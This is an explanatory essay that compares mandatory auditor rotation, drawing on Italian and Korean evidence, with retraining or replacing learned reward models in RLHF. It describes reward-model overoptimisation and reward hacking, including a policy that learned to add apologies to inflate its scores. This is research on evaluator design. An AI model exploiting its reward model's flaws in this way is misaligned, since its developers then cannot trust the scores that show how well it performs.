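# Mandatory auditor rotation and its lessons for refreshing learned reward models

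## Audits, reward models and the question of replacing the evaluator

Mandatory auditor rotation legally requires a company to change its auditor after a set number of years. Governments adopt it because they worry that an auditor who stays too long stops being independent. Critics reply that every new auditor has to learn the company from scratch. *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (Florio, 2024) reports that Italy has had such a rule since 1975, South Korea had one from 2006 to 2010, and the European Union has applied one to listed companies, banks and insurers since 2016.

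Developers of language models face a similar choice. They train a language model against a reward model, which is a second model that scores answers, and with enough training the language model starts producing answers that the reward model scores too highly. The developers can retrain the reward model or replace it, which may remove these errors but may also lose some of what it scored correctly. Audit rotation is a useful comparison because several governments made replacing auditors compulsory (some later reversed the decision) and researchers have spent decades measuring the results. The comparison is limited because a reward model, unlike an auditor, has no fees or friendships at stake.

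### What an audit certifies

Managers write a company's accounts and know far more about the company than its investors do. An external auditor examines the records and gives an opinion on whether the accounts present a "true and fair view" of the company's finances. The auditor doesn't promise that the company is a good investment or that the accounts contain no mistakes.

A company hires and pays its own auditor, so an auditor who wants to keep the client has a reason to go easy on it.

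Outsiders can't tell whether an audit was good, because they see only the finished accounts and a standard opinion that reads the same however thorough the auditor was. The economist Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality in 1981 as the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting and then reports it. That definition helps in thinking about rotation, because a new auditor might well be more willing to report a problem but less able to find one. DeFond and Zhang (2014), in *A review of archival auditing research*, prefer a broader definition, "greater assurance of high financial reporting quality". They also complain that researchers use many proxies for audit quality with little guidance on how to choose among them.

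An audit quality proxy is something measurable that stands in for audit quality. Restatements are one example, because if a company later has to correct its accounts, the auditor probably missed something. Others include audit fees, the size of the audit firm, and accruals. Accruals need a longer explanation because much of the evidence on rotation depends on them.

### Estimating discretionary accruals

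Accruals are the difference between profit and cash flow. A company that sells goods on credit in December books the profit in December but gets the cash in March. A company that owns a factory deducts depreciation every year, though depreciation uses no cash. Most accruals are legitimate, but they depend on judgments such as how many customers will never pay or how fast the factory is wearing out, and a manager who needs to report a higher profit can skew those judgments. Researchers try to identify the accruals that ordinary business explains, and they call the rest discretionary accruals.

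The usual tool is a regression, the modified Jones model. Fiechter and Wallmeier (2026), in *Estimating discretionary accruals in the cross-section of firms*, take companies in the same industry and year, at least 20 of them, and divide every figure by the company's total assets of the year before. Then they fit

total accruals = a₀ + a₁ × (property, plant and equipment) + a₂ × (change in revenue − change in receivables) + residual

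Property, plant and equipment is included because it drives depreciation. Subtracting receivables (money customers still owe) removes credit sales from revenue growth, since managers can manipulate those sales too. The residual is the estimate of discretionary accruals.

Take an invented company with assets of 1,000 million last year.

| Item | Millions | Share of last year's assets |
|---|---|---|
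| Net profit | 60 | 0.06 |
| Cash flow from operations | 70 | 0.07 |
| Total accruals (profit minus cash flow) | −10 | −0.01 |
| Property, plant and equipment | 600 | 0.60 |
| Rise in revenue | 100 | 0.10 |
| Rise in receivables | 40 | 0.04 |

Suppose the regression over the company's industry gives a₀ = −0.02, a₁ = −0.06 and a₂ = 0.10. The company's normal accruals are then −0.02 − 0.036 + 0.006 = −0.05. Its actual accruals are −0.01. The difference is 0.04, or 40 million, which is two thirds of the reported profit. A researcher would count that as a hint that the managers pushed profit up and the auditor let them.

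The residual is a weak hint of manipulation. In Fiechter and Wallmeier's sample of 149,219 company-years from the United States, a quarter of the residuals are 0.046 or more, so the invented company isn't unusual. They also point out that highly profitable companies tend to get positive residuals without any manipulation. The textbook chapter *Earnings management* repeats a classic test in which researchers plant a known amount of manipulation in real accounts and check whether the models detect it. When the planted amount is below 10% of assets, the models generally detect it well under half the time. On accounts with nothing planted, the modified Jones model wrongly flags 10.6% of companies, when the test should flag only 5%. Averages over thousands of companies are more informative than any single residual, but a rotation study that finds no change in discretionary accruals may have used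 a measure too imprecise to detect one.

*Measuring Audit Quality* (Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, 2021) tested 14 proxies for audit quality against a more direct measure, the specific audit failures alleged in 141 enforcement cases by the US securities regulator and 153 investor lawsuits. Restatements predicted all six of the most common allegations. Total accruals also predicted all six when tested alone, but only one when the other proxies were included in the same regression. Nearly all these cases ended in settlements, so the allegations are not proven failures. Two of the 14 proxies are the auditor's tenure (consecutive years with the same company) and whether the client is new. Rotation changes both by definition, so neither can measure whether rotation worked.

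### Firm rotation, partner rotation and voluntary change

Mandatory audit firm rotation requires a company to change audit firms, while partner rotation requires only a new person to lead the audit, so the firm can stay, along with its staff and files. Partner rotation therefore loses less knowledge, but the new partner has to look for faults in a colleague's work instead of a competitor's.

The United States chose partner rotation. As Florio recounts, it set the limit at seven years in 1978 and cut it to five in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. In 2011 the US audit regulator raised the idea of firm rotation, received 684 comment letters, most of them opposed, and never made a formal proposal. In 2013 the House of Representatives passed a bill to forbid the regulator from requiring it.

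Companies also change auditors voluntarily, but evidence from those changes is much harder to interpret. A company may drop its auditor because of a dispute over the accounts, and if the accounts then get worse, the dispute could explain the decline as well as the change of auditor could. Long tenure has the same problem where no rule limits it, since companies with few accounting troubles may have little reason to switch. A legal deadline removes most of that choice, so evidence from countries that imposed one is especially useful. Florio notes that earlier reviews found many studies using tenure as a substitute for rotation despite this problem.

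### How a reward model is trained and used

For many tasks, nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives humour as an example. But people can usually say which of two answers they prefer, and reinforcement learning from human feedback starts from these choices.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set out the standard procedure. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. After thousands of these labels, developers train a reward model, typically a language model with an added output layer that gives a single number. They assume that scores and preferences are connected by the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

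P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, there is a 50% chance that a person prefers A. If A leads by one point, the chance is 73%, and if it leads by two, 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding 100 to every score would not change the probabilities. Raw scores from two reward models therefore aren't comparable until somebody puts them on a common scale, which complicates replacing one model with the other.

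Then comes the training of the language model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of the policy. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This repeats for thousands of steps with no person reading along. (Some developers use a judge in place of the reward model or beside it: a language model prompted to grade outputs.)

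The reward model learned from answers the policy wrote before this training began. As the policy changes, its answers resemble those examples less, and the scores become less trustworthy. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy learned to apologise and received inflated scores, and the training run collapsed.

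Developers usually add a brake, the KL penalty. The policy then trains on

r(answer) − λ × log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

where π is the probability that the current policy gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability under the starting model, and λ sets the strength of the brake. If the policy has become ten times as likely to write some answer, the logarithm is 2.3, and with λ = 0.1 that answer loses 0.23 points. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, in units called nats. It is zero when nothing has changed and grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. In effect the penalty charges the policy for leaving the territory where the reward model had examples to learn from.

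### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation is training past the point where a higher score from the reward model stops meaning a better answer. Researchers had often noticed it but rarely measured it, because measuring it properly would mean paying people to grade answers throughout training.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They treated its scores as the true reward, which they called the gold reward, and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then trained policies against the smaller models and tracked both scores. The smaller model's score kept rising during policy training, while the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell.

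For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed this curve closely:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. Roughly, α is how much the policy gains per unit of distance, and β is how fast the reward model's flaws reduce that gain. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain returns to zero at d = exp(α/β). The peak is therefore always at 1/e, or about 37%, of the distance at which the gain disappears. With invented values of α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the gain peaks at 0.74 when d is 7.4 (55 nats) and disappears when d is 20 (about 400 nats).

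Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve by trying several, which would normally be grounds for suspicion, but they did test it. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers and the one the reward model scores highest is kept. For this method, they settled on a similar curve, d(α − βd), using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the policy could move further before the gold reward began to fall. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the KL penalty did no more than stopping the training early would have done, though according to the paper this finding may be sensitive to its settings. On that evidence, the penalty limits how far the policy moves but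 does not correct the evaluator's errors.

These were models of the GPT-3 generation, and the experiment can't reveal cases where the gold model itself misjudges what people want. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) still finds the same rise and fall with a learned reward model, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) finds it with written grading criteria. In the latter, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined while the training score rose to 72%.

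A flawed scorer does not always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a scorer that adds the same constant to every answer's correct score. It still ranks the answers perfectly, so the policy has nothing to exploit. Errors do harm when they favour some kinds of answer over others, because training steers the policy towards the favoured answers.

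Replacing the evaluator is one way to address such errors, but it discards whatever the old one had learned. A result from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, can help gauge that loss. They show, in a simplified mathematical model, that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed to the policy. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model fit the predicted dependence on M well. If we ignore constants and assume that labels are the binding limit, going from 100,000 labels to 50,000 lowers the achievable gain by about 3%, and starting again with 1,000 lowers it by a little over a fifth.

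Those experiments suggest that forgetting does fairly little harm, but all their labels concern answers from the fixed starting model. A refresh (any change of evaluator over time, whether by retraining, updating or replacement) can add labels for answers the policy has since learned to write. However, it can also lose calibration, the match between scores and true quality that the old evaluator had built up from past cases. For both auditors and reward models, the question is whether changing the evaluator limits the exploitation of its flaws or discards what it had learned.

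## Why a long-serving evaluator might get worse or better: the theory

Accountants have argued for decades about whether long auditor tenure does more good than harm. A reward model's parameters stay fixed while the policy trains against it, so the model neither learns nor becomes more lenient, and its failures need a different explanation.

### Fees that an auditor wants to keep

The economic argument against long tenure goes back to DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation*. It assumes that the first audit of a company costs more than later ones because the auditor has to learn the business. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the economics of product differentiation in Auditing*, explain what follows. Audit firms competing for a new client push the first year's fee below what the work costs ("low balling"). The winner makes up the loss later by charging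 more than the work costs. Economists call these later profits quasi-rents because they repay an earlier investment. An auditor who loses the client too soon never gets the investment back, so the client can apply pressure by threatening to leave.

Suppose an audit costs the audit firm 130 in the first year and 100 in every later year. (The figures are invented and ignore interest.) A firm that expects to keep the client for ten years breaks even by charging 103 a year. It loses 27 in the first year and earns 3 in each of the other nine. If the client leaves after four years, the firm has recovered only 9 of the 27.

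Supporters of rotation expect it to weaken the client's threat to dismiss the auditor. In an example from *Auditor tenure and rotation* (Lennox, 2014), an auditor who earns $10 a year and expects to keep the client for ten more years has $100 at stake. A rule that forces a change after five years cuts that to $50.

But that example keeps the yearly profit fixed. In a competitive market, shorter terms should raise fees, because the firm has fewer years to recover its first-year costs. With a five-year limit, the firm in the invented example needs to charge 106 a year, and after its first audit it still has 24 to recover instead of 27. Averaged over the whole term, the amount at stake falls only from 13.5 to 12. If fees adjust like this, rotation improves independence much less than Lennox's figures suggest, though it still leaves an auditor in the last year with no future fees to protect.

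DeAngelo also argued that auditors have a reason to stay honest. An auditor who bends the rules for one client may lose other clients if the public finds out, so a large audit firm has more to lose from cheating than a small one. Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had yet shown that audits get cheaper with experience, as DeAngelo assumed, but records of audit hours in Italy and South Korea later gave the assumption some support.

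Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, tested whether dependence on large clients made local offices of the five largest audit firms in the United States more lenient. Even the largest client accounted for less than 0.2% of the client sales audited by a whole firm, but the average client accounted for about 8% of those audited by a local office, so losing a large one could mean staff cuts. The offices were nevertheless stricter with their larger clients. Among 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow in 1996, those that were large relative to the office were more likely to receive a going-concern opinion, a warning that the company may not survive the coming year. Larger clients also had smaller accruals.

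Reynolds and Francis attribute this to auditors' fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation. Their result counts against the fee argument, but they measured client size, not tenure, and their data predate the Enron scandal.

Future fees might even protect independence. Summer (1998), in *Does Mandatory Rotation Enhance Auditor Independence?*, makes this case with a two-period game. A company wants a loan for a project that is either safe or risky. Lenders can't tell which, so they rely on the auditor's report and charge less interest if they believe the project is safe. Some auditors are always honest. Others are opportunists who will call a risky project safe in return for a share of the interest saved. But if the project then fails, lenders realise what happened, the client has to find another auditor, and the opportunist loses the second period's profits.

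In this model, an opportunist who can stay for both periods reports risky projects honestly at least some of the time in the first, while one who must leave after one period never does, because they gain nothing from honesty. Arruñada and Paz-Ares (1997) likewise conclude in *Mandatory Rotation of Company Auditors* that rotation plausibly weakens the incentive to be independent, at least for auditors with a diversified business, and that it makes audits more expensive.

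DeAngelo and Summer both assume that the auditor wants to keep the client. In DeAngelo's account, the auditor risks losing the client by giving an honest opinion that the client dislikes, while in Summer's the risk comes from giving a dishonest opinion that investors discover. Summer's conclusion therefore depends on investors discovering false reports while the auditor still has something to lose. If discovery took ten years, it would do little to discipline the auditor.

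### Familiarity and knowledge

An auditor can also become less critical for reasons unrelated to fees. Lennox notes that someone who audits the same client for many years may grow complacent or trust the client's managers too much. Changing only the lead partner may not solve this, because junior staff and audit managers do much of the work and may have grown just as close to the client. Florio adds that a partner may unconsciously come to feel part of the client's management team.

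Another worry is that an auditor's routines go stale. Florio describes auditors who repeat the same tests each year or trust earlier work too much. A newcomer may see problems that the predecessor missed. Even an honest auditor who isn't friends with the managers leaves the same gaps by running the same checks every year, and the managers have time to find them. Of all the audit arguments, this one applies best to reward models.

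Opponents of rotation reply that a new auditor starts out knowing less about the company. Someone who has audited it for years can better judge whether an unusual accounting choice is reasonable, and a newcomer may miss a serious error while still learning the business. Lennox also points out that much of this knowledge is useless elsewhere, because no two companies are alike. An auditor who can stay for only five years therefore has less reason to acquire it than one who might stay for twenty. If so, a rotation rule could lower audit quality throughout the term, not only in the first year or two after a change.

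Companies can also reopen the contract to bids and let the current auditor compete. *Audit Retendering and Mandatory Auditor Rotation* (2019) models this as an auction in which the incumbent knows more about the company than the other bidders do. The paper finds that the company can expect to pay extra for the incumbent's advantage, but that investors learn something from whether the incumbent keeps the job. In the model, the audit report is therefore always more informative than under mandatory rotation, where investors learn nothing from a change of auditor because the law requires it of everybody.

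A deadline also leaves the company free to choose the next auditor. *Mandatory audit firm rotation* (Lu and Sivaramakrishnan, 2009) includes this choice in its model, where some auditors lean towards conservative accounting, others towards aggressive accounting, and companies shop for the bias they want. A new auditor with the same bias as the old one would look at the records afresh but repeat many of the same misjudgments.

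### The year before a change

Under a rotation rule, the auditor knows which year will be the last. Lennox describes a possible "lame duck" effect. With no future fees from this client, the auditor has less reason to work hard, and the audit firm may move its most experienced staff to clients it can keep.

But the departing auditor also has a reason to be more careful, because a successor will soon review the work. When only the partner changes, according to a research summary from Singapore Management University, an incoming partner who finds the previous audit unsatisfactory may tell others in the firm, which hurts the predecessor's reputation. Theory alone can't settle which effect is larger, but Aier, Jones and colleagues found that outgoing auditors issue more going-concern opinions in their last year, as we might expect if they no longer need to please the client.

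### How a fixed judge goes wrong

Scores can mislead even when nobody has a motive to distort them. Suppose a policy writes 100 answers to a prompt, and a judge or reward model scores them. Each answer's true quality is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is the answer's true quality plus an error drawn independently from the same distribution.

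This judge is unbiased, since its errors average to zero over all answers. It's also fairly accurate. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives the correlation between score and quality as 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε² is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the quality. Here the correlation is 0.71, so the judge picks the better of two random answers 75% of the time.

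If we keep only the answer with the highest score, that score will be about 3.55 on average, because the largest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.51 and these scores have a standard deviation of √2. Only about 1.77 of it is true quality. The other half is error, because picking the highest score favors answers the judge happened to overrate as well as good ones. Gao and colleagues give the general rule for normal distributions: the share of the winning score that reflects true quality is Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

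This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a partial remedy, shrinking each score towards the average to allow for the noise, which in this example means halving every score. The winner's score then matches its quality on average, but the same answer still wins, so the remedy does not improve the policy.

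A second judge corrects the first only to the extent that the two make different mistakes. Suppose the second judge is as accurate as the first and scores the winning answer. It still overrates that answer by about 0.8 × 1.77 = 1.42 if the two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.8, and by 0 on average if their errors are uncorrelated. Researchers have to measure how different real judges' mistakes are. Even a fully independent judge loses its advantage once it does the selecting. If it picks the best of 100 new answers, the winner's score again contains about 1.77 of error.

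Random error can't explain overoptimisation by itself, because in this example more selection always helps. The winner's true quality is 1.09 when the judge chooses from 10 answers, 1.77 with 100 and 2.29 with 1,000. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) makes the same assumptions about noise and finds that the expected gold reward is a fixed multiple of the expected score, so the two rise together. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward eventually fell, so they concluded that either the errors had a different distribution or some other mechanism was involved. *Embedded Agency* describes one candidate, extremal Goodhart, in which strong selection reaches unusual cases where the measure differs sharply from the goal.

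A small change to the example produces such a fall. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a needless apology. These answers are on average 1 point worse than the others, but the judge overrates them by 10 points, on top of its usual random error. A sample of ten answers will hardly ever include one, but a sample of a thousand includes at least one about 63% of the time, and the judge then nearly always picks an answer with an apology.

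Suppose the developers can replace this judge with one that doesn't have the flaw. The new judge has learned from fewer labels, so the standard deviation of its random errors is 2 instead of 1. The average true quality of the winning answer is then as follows.

| Answers to choose from | Old judge, with the flaw | New judge, noisier but without the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.07 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 1.51 | 1.12 |
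| 1,000 | 0.33 | 1.45 |

In this invented example, replacing the judge does harm when the judge chooses from 100 answers but helps a lot when it chooses from 1,000. The new judge is right on only about 65% of random pairs of answers, against roughly 75% for the old one, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would always keep the old judge. The example shows why the value of a refresh can depend on how hard the policy has already optimised against the evaluator.

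Reinforcement learning can make such a flaw matter sooner. Best-of-n selection only picks from answers that the starting policy writes, so the apologies stay at one in a thousand. In reinforcement learning, they become more common with each update that rewards them.

### How often to change

A simple model shows how the cost of changing evaluators trades off against the cost of keeping one too long. It's an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data here. Let c be the one-off loss at each changeover, such as the errors a new auditor makes while learning the company. Let k be the amount by which the evaluator's performance worsens in each period. A period could be a year of audits or a thousand training steps. If every evaluator serves for T periods, the loss from worsening grows from 0 to kT and averages kT/2, so

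average loss per period = c/T + kT/2

Longer terms spread the loss from each changeover over more periods but leave more time for performance to worsen. If each changeover causes a loss of c, and the loss from worsening performance grows by k per period, then a term of T periods has an average loss of c/T + kT/2 per period. This is smallest when T = √(2c/k). With c = 9 and k = 0.5, the best term is 6 periods and the average loss is 3.

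Suppose a better handover cuts c to 2.25, because the departing auditor shares more of the files or the reward model's developers reuse the old preference labels. The best term then falls to 3 periods and the average loss to 1.5. So keeping more of the old evaluator's knowledge is a reason to change evaluators more often.

The exact date matters less than we might expect. With the original c of 9, waiting 9 periods instead of 6 raises the average loss only from 3 to 3.25. Changing far too often raises the loss more, with a 2-period term giving an average of 5.

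The model makes several strong assumptions, most importantly that k is positive. If an auditor's growing knowledge outweighs any loss of independence, performance improves with tenure and the best policy is never to force a change. The model also treats c as fixed, but Lennox's point about incentives implies that shorter terms might make auditors learn less each year.

It also assumes that each new evaluator starts with none of its predecessor's errors. Suppose every successor inherits 80% of the accumulated loss, perhaps because the developers trained both reward models on similar data. The average loss becomes c/T + 4.5kT. The best term is then only 2 periods, and even then the average loss is 9, three times as high as when successors inherit nothing. When successors inherit most of the old errors, finding a different kind of evaluator helps much more than replacing evaluators more often.

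### Where audits and reward models differ

Auditing differs most clearly from reward modeling in how familiarity causes problems. An auditor may grow too familiar with the company, whereas a reward model learns nothing about the policy during training. Instead, the policy adapts to the reward model's errors. The closest equivalent in auditing is a manager who has learned which records the auditor never checks, but that manager sees audit results once a year, while a policy gets scores at each of thousands of steps.

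| In an audit | In training against a reward model | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor wants to keep the client's fees | No equivalent | A reward model earns nothing, and the policy can't dismiss it |
| The auditor grows close to the managers | The policy learns what the reward model overrates | The familiarity runs in the opposite direction |
| The auditor repeats the same tests and leaves the same gaps | The reward model makes the same errors throughout training | This is the closest match, though a policy can find the gaps much faster than managers can |
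| A new auditor knows less about the company | A new reward model may have fewer labels and larger errors | Developers can copy the old labels and parameters exactly, while much of an auditor's knowledge leaves with the auditor |
| A short term gives the auditor less reason to learn the company | Developers may collect fewer labels for a reward model they expect to replace soon | The incentive affects the developers and not the evaluator |
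| The auditor works harder because a successor will inspect the files | A second reward model can rescore old answers | Rescoring can uncover errors, but the prospect of it doesn't make the first reward model more careful |
| Investors may punish an auditor who has signed a false report | No equivalent | A reward model has no reputation to protect |

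## National rotation rules in Italy and South Korea

The simple model above has two unknowns, how much a company loses each time a new auditor arrives and how much its audits worsen with each further year. Italy has forced listed companies to change audit firms for decades, and South Korea did so from 2006 to 2010, so researchers could study changes of auditor that the companies hadn't chosen. Most found that the new audit firm does no better work than the old one, at least in its first years. In Italy, audits even seem to improve up to the ninth year, when the law ends the relationship. If so, the model's second unknown is negative over those years. Italian companies can't be used to study what would happen in year 20, because none may keep an auditor that long.

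### Italy's nine-year limit

Italy first limited audit terms in 1975, in the same decree that made audits compulsory for listed companies. A company hired an audit firm for three years and could renew the contract twice, so the firm could stay for up to nine years. The firm then had to wait five years before auditing that company again. The rule applied first to the largest listed companies, and to the others by the mid-1980s. Tempo, in *Audit firms, audit partners and their impact on audit job*, traces how the limits changed afterwards.

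| Year of the law | Limit for the audit firm | Limit for the partner | Wait before the firm may return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Three years, renewable twice (nine in all) | None | Five years |
| 1998 | Three years, renewable twice (nine in all) | None | Three years |
| 2005 | Six years, renewable once (12 in all) | Six years | Three years |
| 2006 | One term of nine years | Six years | Three years |
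| 2010 | One term of nine years | Seven years | Three years |

The food company Parmalat went bankrupt in 2003 despite the nine-year limit on audit firms. Tempo suggests that changing audit firms may achieve little unless partners must change too, and lawmakers added a partner limit in 2005. The same law raised the limit for firms to 12 years, but a decree the next year restored the nine-year limit, now as a single term with no renewals.

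European Union law now sets a basic limit of ten years on how long a company can keep the same auditor. Audit Analytics' *Auditor Changes and Audit Fees in Italy* reports that Italy kept its nine-year limit when it adapted its rules in 2016. In April 2022, shareholders of the Italian company Hera appointed KPMG for the nine years from 2024 to 2032, according to Hera Group's *Independent auditors* page. This gave KPMG 20 months to prepare before its first audit year began.

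Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, describe an Italian market where the large international audit firms have more than 90% of listed companies as clients. Italian law bars these firms from selling many other services to the companies they audit, so fees for work such as consulting confound the evidence less than elsewhere. Auditors in Italy also face fewer lawsuits than in the United States. One index of litigation risk scores Italy at 6.22 and the United States at 15, the maximum.

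Under the original rule, a company could drop its auditor after three or six years, but most companies in Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta's sample kept theirs for all nine. The option could still have mattered, because an auditor may go easy on a client to make sure of renewal, and the client then never uses the option.

### What a forced change costs

Zanella, in *The Dark Side of the Audit Firm Rotation Rule*, lists three problems that critics of rotation fear: the departing auditor may stop trying, the client may pay more, and the new auditor may do poor work while still learning. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, tested all three on Italian companies. They had data on both audit fees and hours, which most countries keep private. The hours are useful because a low fee alone could reflect either a low price or careless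 work.

Departing auditors did not cut their effort, and the quality of their work didn't fall. But they charged 7% more than normal in the final year. Cameran, Francis and colleagues suspect opportunism, and it's easy to see why: the auditor has to leave anyway and no longer needs to keep the client happy with a reasonable price. There is a more charitable reading. Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio, in *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule*, cite the same results as evidence that effort rises before a forced change, in which case some of the 7% paid for extra work. (Pettinicchio worked on both studies.)

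The new auditor worked 17% more hours than normal in the first year and charged 16% less. If both percentages refer to the same normal year, the fee per hour was 0.84/1.17, or about 72% of the usual rate. The Italian hours support DeAngelo's assumption that a first audit takes more work than later ones, but they suggest a smaller gap than the 30% in the previous section's invented example.

Later fees were above normal, by more than enough to offset the first-year discount. The theory of low balling predicts this, and in Italy an audit firm could be fairly confident of having nine years to recover its first-year loss. Audit Analytics examined 100 large and medium-sized Italian companies and found that 11 had changed auditors between 2016 and 2017, seven of them after the full nine years. Fees fell at seven of the 11, but a two-year comparison can make rotation appear to save money because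 it includes the first-year discount and misses the higher fees that come later.

Competition may not explain the whole pattern, though. Horton and colleagues mention an antitrust investigation that found in 2000 that Italy's big audit firms had colluded over fees. The low-balling explanation depends on firms competing for clients until their expected profit is gone. If Italy's firms were colluding, some of the higher later fees may have been profit rather than repayment of an earlier loss.

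Cameran, Francis and colleagues found that audits got worse after rotation, with lower earnings quality in a new auditor's first three years than in later ones. Horton and colleagues add that the same study found no significant change in the rotation year alone. The evidence for a decline therefore comes from grouping three years together and does not point to a sudden drop at rotation. Cameran, Francis and colleagues concluded from both the higher costs and the lower quality that the Italian evidence doesn't support mandatory rotation.

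Every company in the data is subject to the nine-year limit, even in the "normal" years in the middle of a term. If the limit itself raises fees or discourages auditors from learning about their clients, it does so in those years too, and comparing them with other years can't reveal the effect.

### Why auditors became stricter in the last three years

Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta studied the same rule and expected auditors to be strictest in years seven to nine, when their appointment could no longer be renewed. Their sample has 1,184 company-years from 171 non-financial companies between 1985 and 2004. All of these companies were forced to change auditors and used one of the large audit firms.

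Italy has too few listed companies in each industry and year for the modified Jones model, so they used a simpler measure, abnormal working capital accruals:

abnormal accruals = working capital − (last year's working capital / last year's sales) × this year's sales

Working capital here means short-term assets such as stock and unpaid customer bills, minus short-term debts to suppliers and others, excluding cash and loans. The formula assumes that working capital normally grows in proportion to sales. Suppose a company's sales rise from 1,000 million to 1,100 million. If its working capital was 200 million, it should now be 220 million. If the accounts show 240 million, the abnormal part is 20 million, or 1.8% of sales. Customers may be paying more slowly, or managers may be counting bills that nobody will ever pay.

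Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta then compared years within the same company, controlling for size, cash flow, debt, growth and several other differences. On average, abnormal accruals were lower in the last three-year term than in the first by 1.2% of sales. For the invented company, that would reduce reported profit by about 13 million. Before estimating this difference, the researchers removed the observations that had an unusually large effect on the results, a different set in each regression. This keeps a few unusual cases from distorting the results, but it also gives the researchers some influence over the answer.

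The study treats lower accruals as a sign of better auditing because it equates caution with quality. This is debatable, because an auditor who makes a healthy company look weak has also got the accounts wrong. Two further tests help a little. One measures how quickly bad news reaches the accounts. When investors learn of a problem, the share price falls at once, and under cautious accounting much of the loss appears in the same year's profit. In the 784 company-years with the necessary data, losses appeared faster during the auditor's last term than during the first.

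The other test concerns investors, who should react more strongly to profit figures they trust. Extra profit worth 1% of the share price was associated with a return about 1.6 percentage points higher in the last term than in the first. Investors have money at stake and no interest in the debate over rotation, though they might still be wrong about auditors.

Two explanations predict the observed pattern, in which auditors are strictest in their last three years. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta favour the one based on reappointment. For six years the auditor wants to be renewed and tolerates optimistic accounts, then becomes stricter once renewal is no longer possible. A rival firm will also soon read the files, which gives the auditor another reason to be strict. The other explanation is that auditors learn more about the client over time. Horton and colleagues say the Italian results can't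 separate the two.

The evidence is mixed on whether learning or the wish for reappointment explains the pattern. In simple averages, accruals hardly differed between the first and second terms, and most of the fall came in the third. This favours reappointment, because we would expect learning to bring its largest gains early. But Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta cite records from Consob, Italy's stock market regulator, which suspends audit partners it suspects of breaking auditing standards. Of these sanctions, 58% concerned auditors in their first three years with the client, although the first term makes up only 39% of the company-years in the paper's sample. The rate fell in each later term. If only the wish for renewal mattered, auditors in years four to six should have been sanctioned as often as those in years one to three. The low quality that Cameran, Francis and colleagues found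 in the first three years also looks more like inexperience. Both learning and the wish for renewal probably played a part.

The 2006 decree replaced the three terms with a single nine-year term, so an auditor no longer has a renewal to seek in year two or year five. This change is a good test of whether the wish for renewal had been holding auditors back. If they became stricter in those years after the reform, it had. If they still improve slowly over the nine years, learning is the better explanation. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta expected the reform to help because it removed the wish for renewal, and they called for research on it.

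The behaviour of Italian auditors has a lesson for reward models only if the auditors were learning, rather than just reacting to the end of renewals. The lesson would be that some of an evaluator's value comes from years of experience with the same subject, which a replacement has to build up again. Even then, it would apply only where developers keep collecting labels and using them.

### Clients of smaller audit firms

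Both Italian studies discussed so far concern large audit firms. *Audit firm rotation, audit fees and audit quality* (Corbella, Florio and colleagues, 2015) also covers other firms. It uses public documents covering 1,583 company-years between 1998 and 2011, and assesses audit quality with two measures of earnings management. Quality improved after a change of audit firm among companies whose auditor was not one of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). Those companies paid the same total fees as before, while clients of the Big Four paid less.

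This fits DeAngelo's argument that small audit firms have less to lose by giving in to a client, so the case for rotation is strongest for those firms' clients.

In an earlier draft, however, Corbella and colleagues reported an improvement across the whole sample, with no split between large and small firms, and no change in total fees. In the published version, they found the improvement only among clients of smaller firms, and a fall in fees for clients of the Big Four. Researchers revise their samples and methods for good reasons, but a result that changes this much between versions is probably sensitive to choices that other researchers would have made differently.

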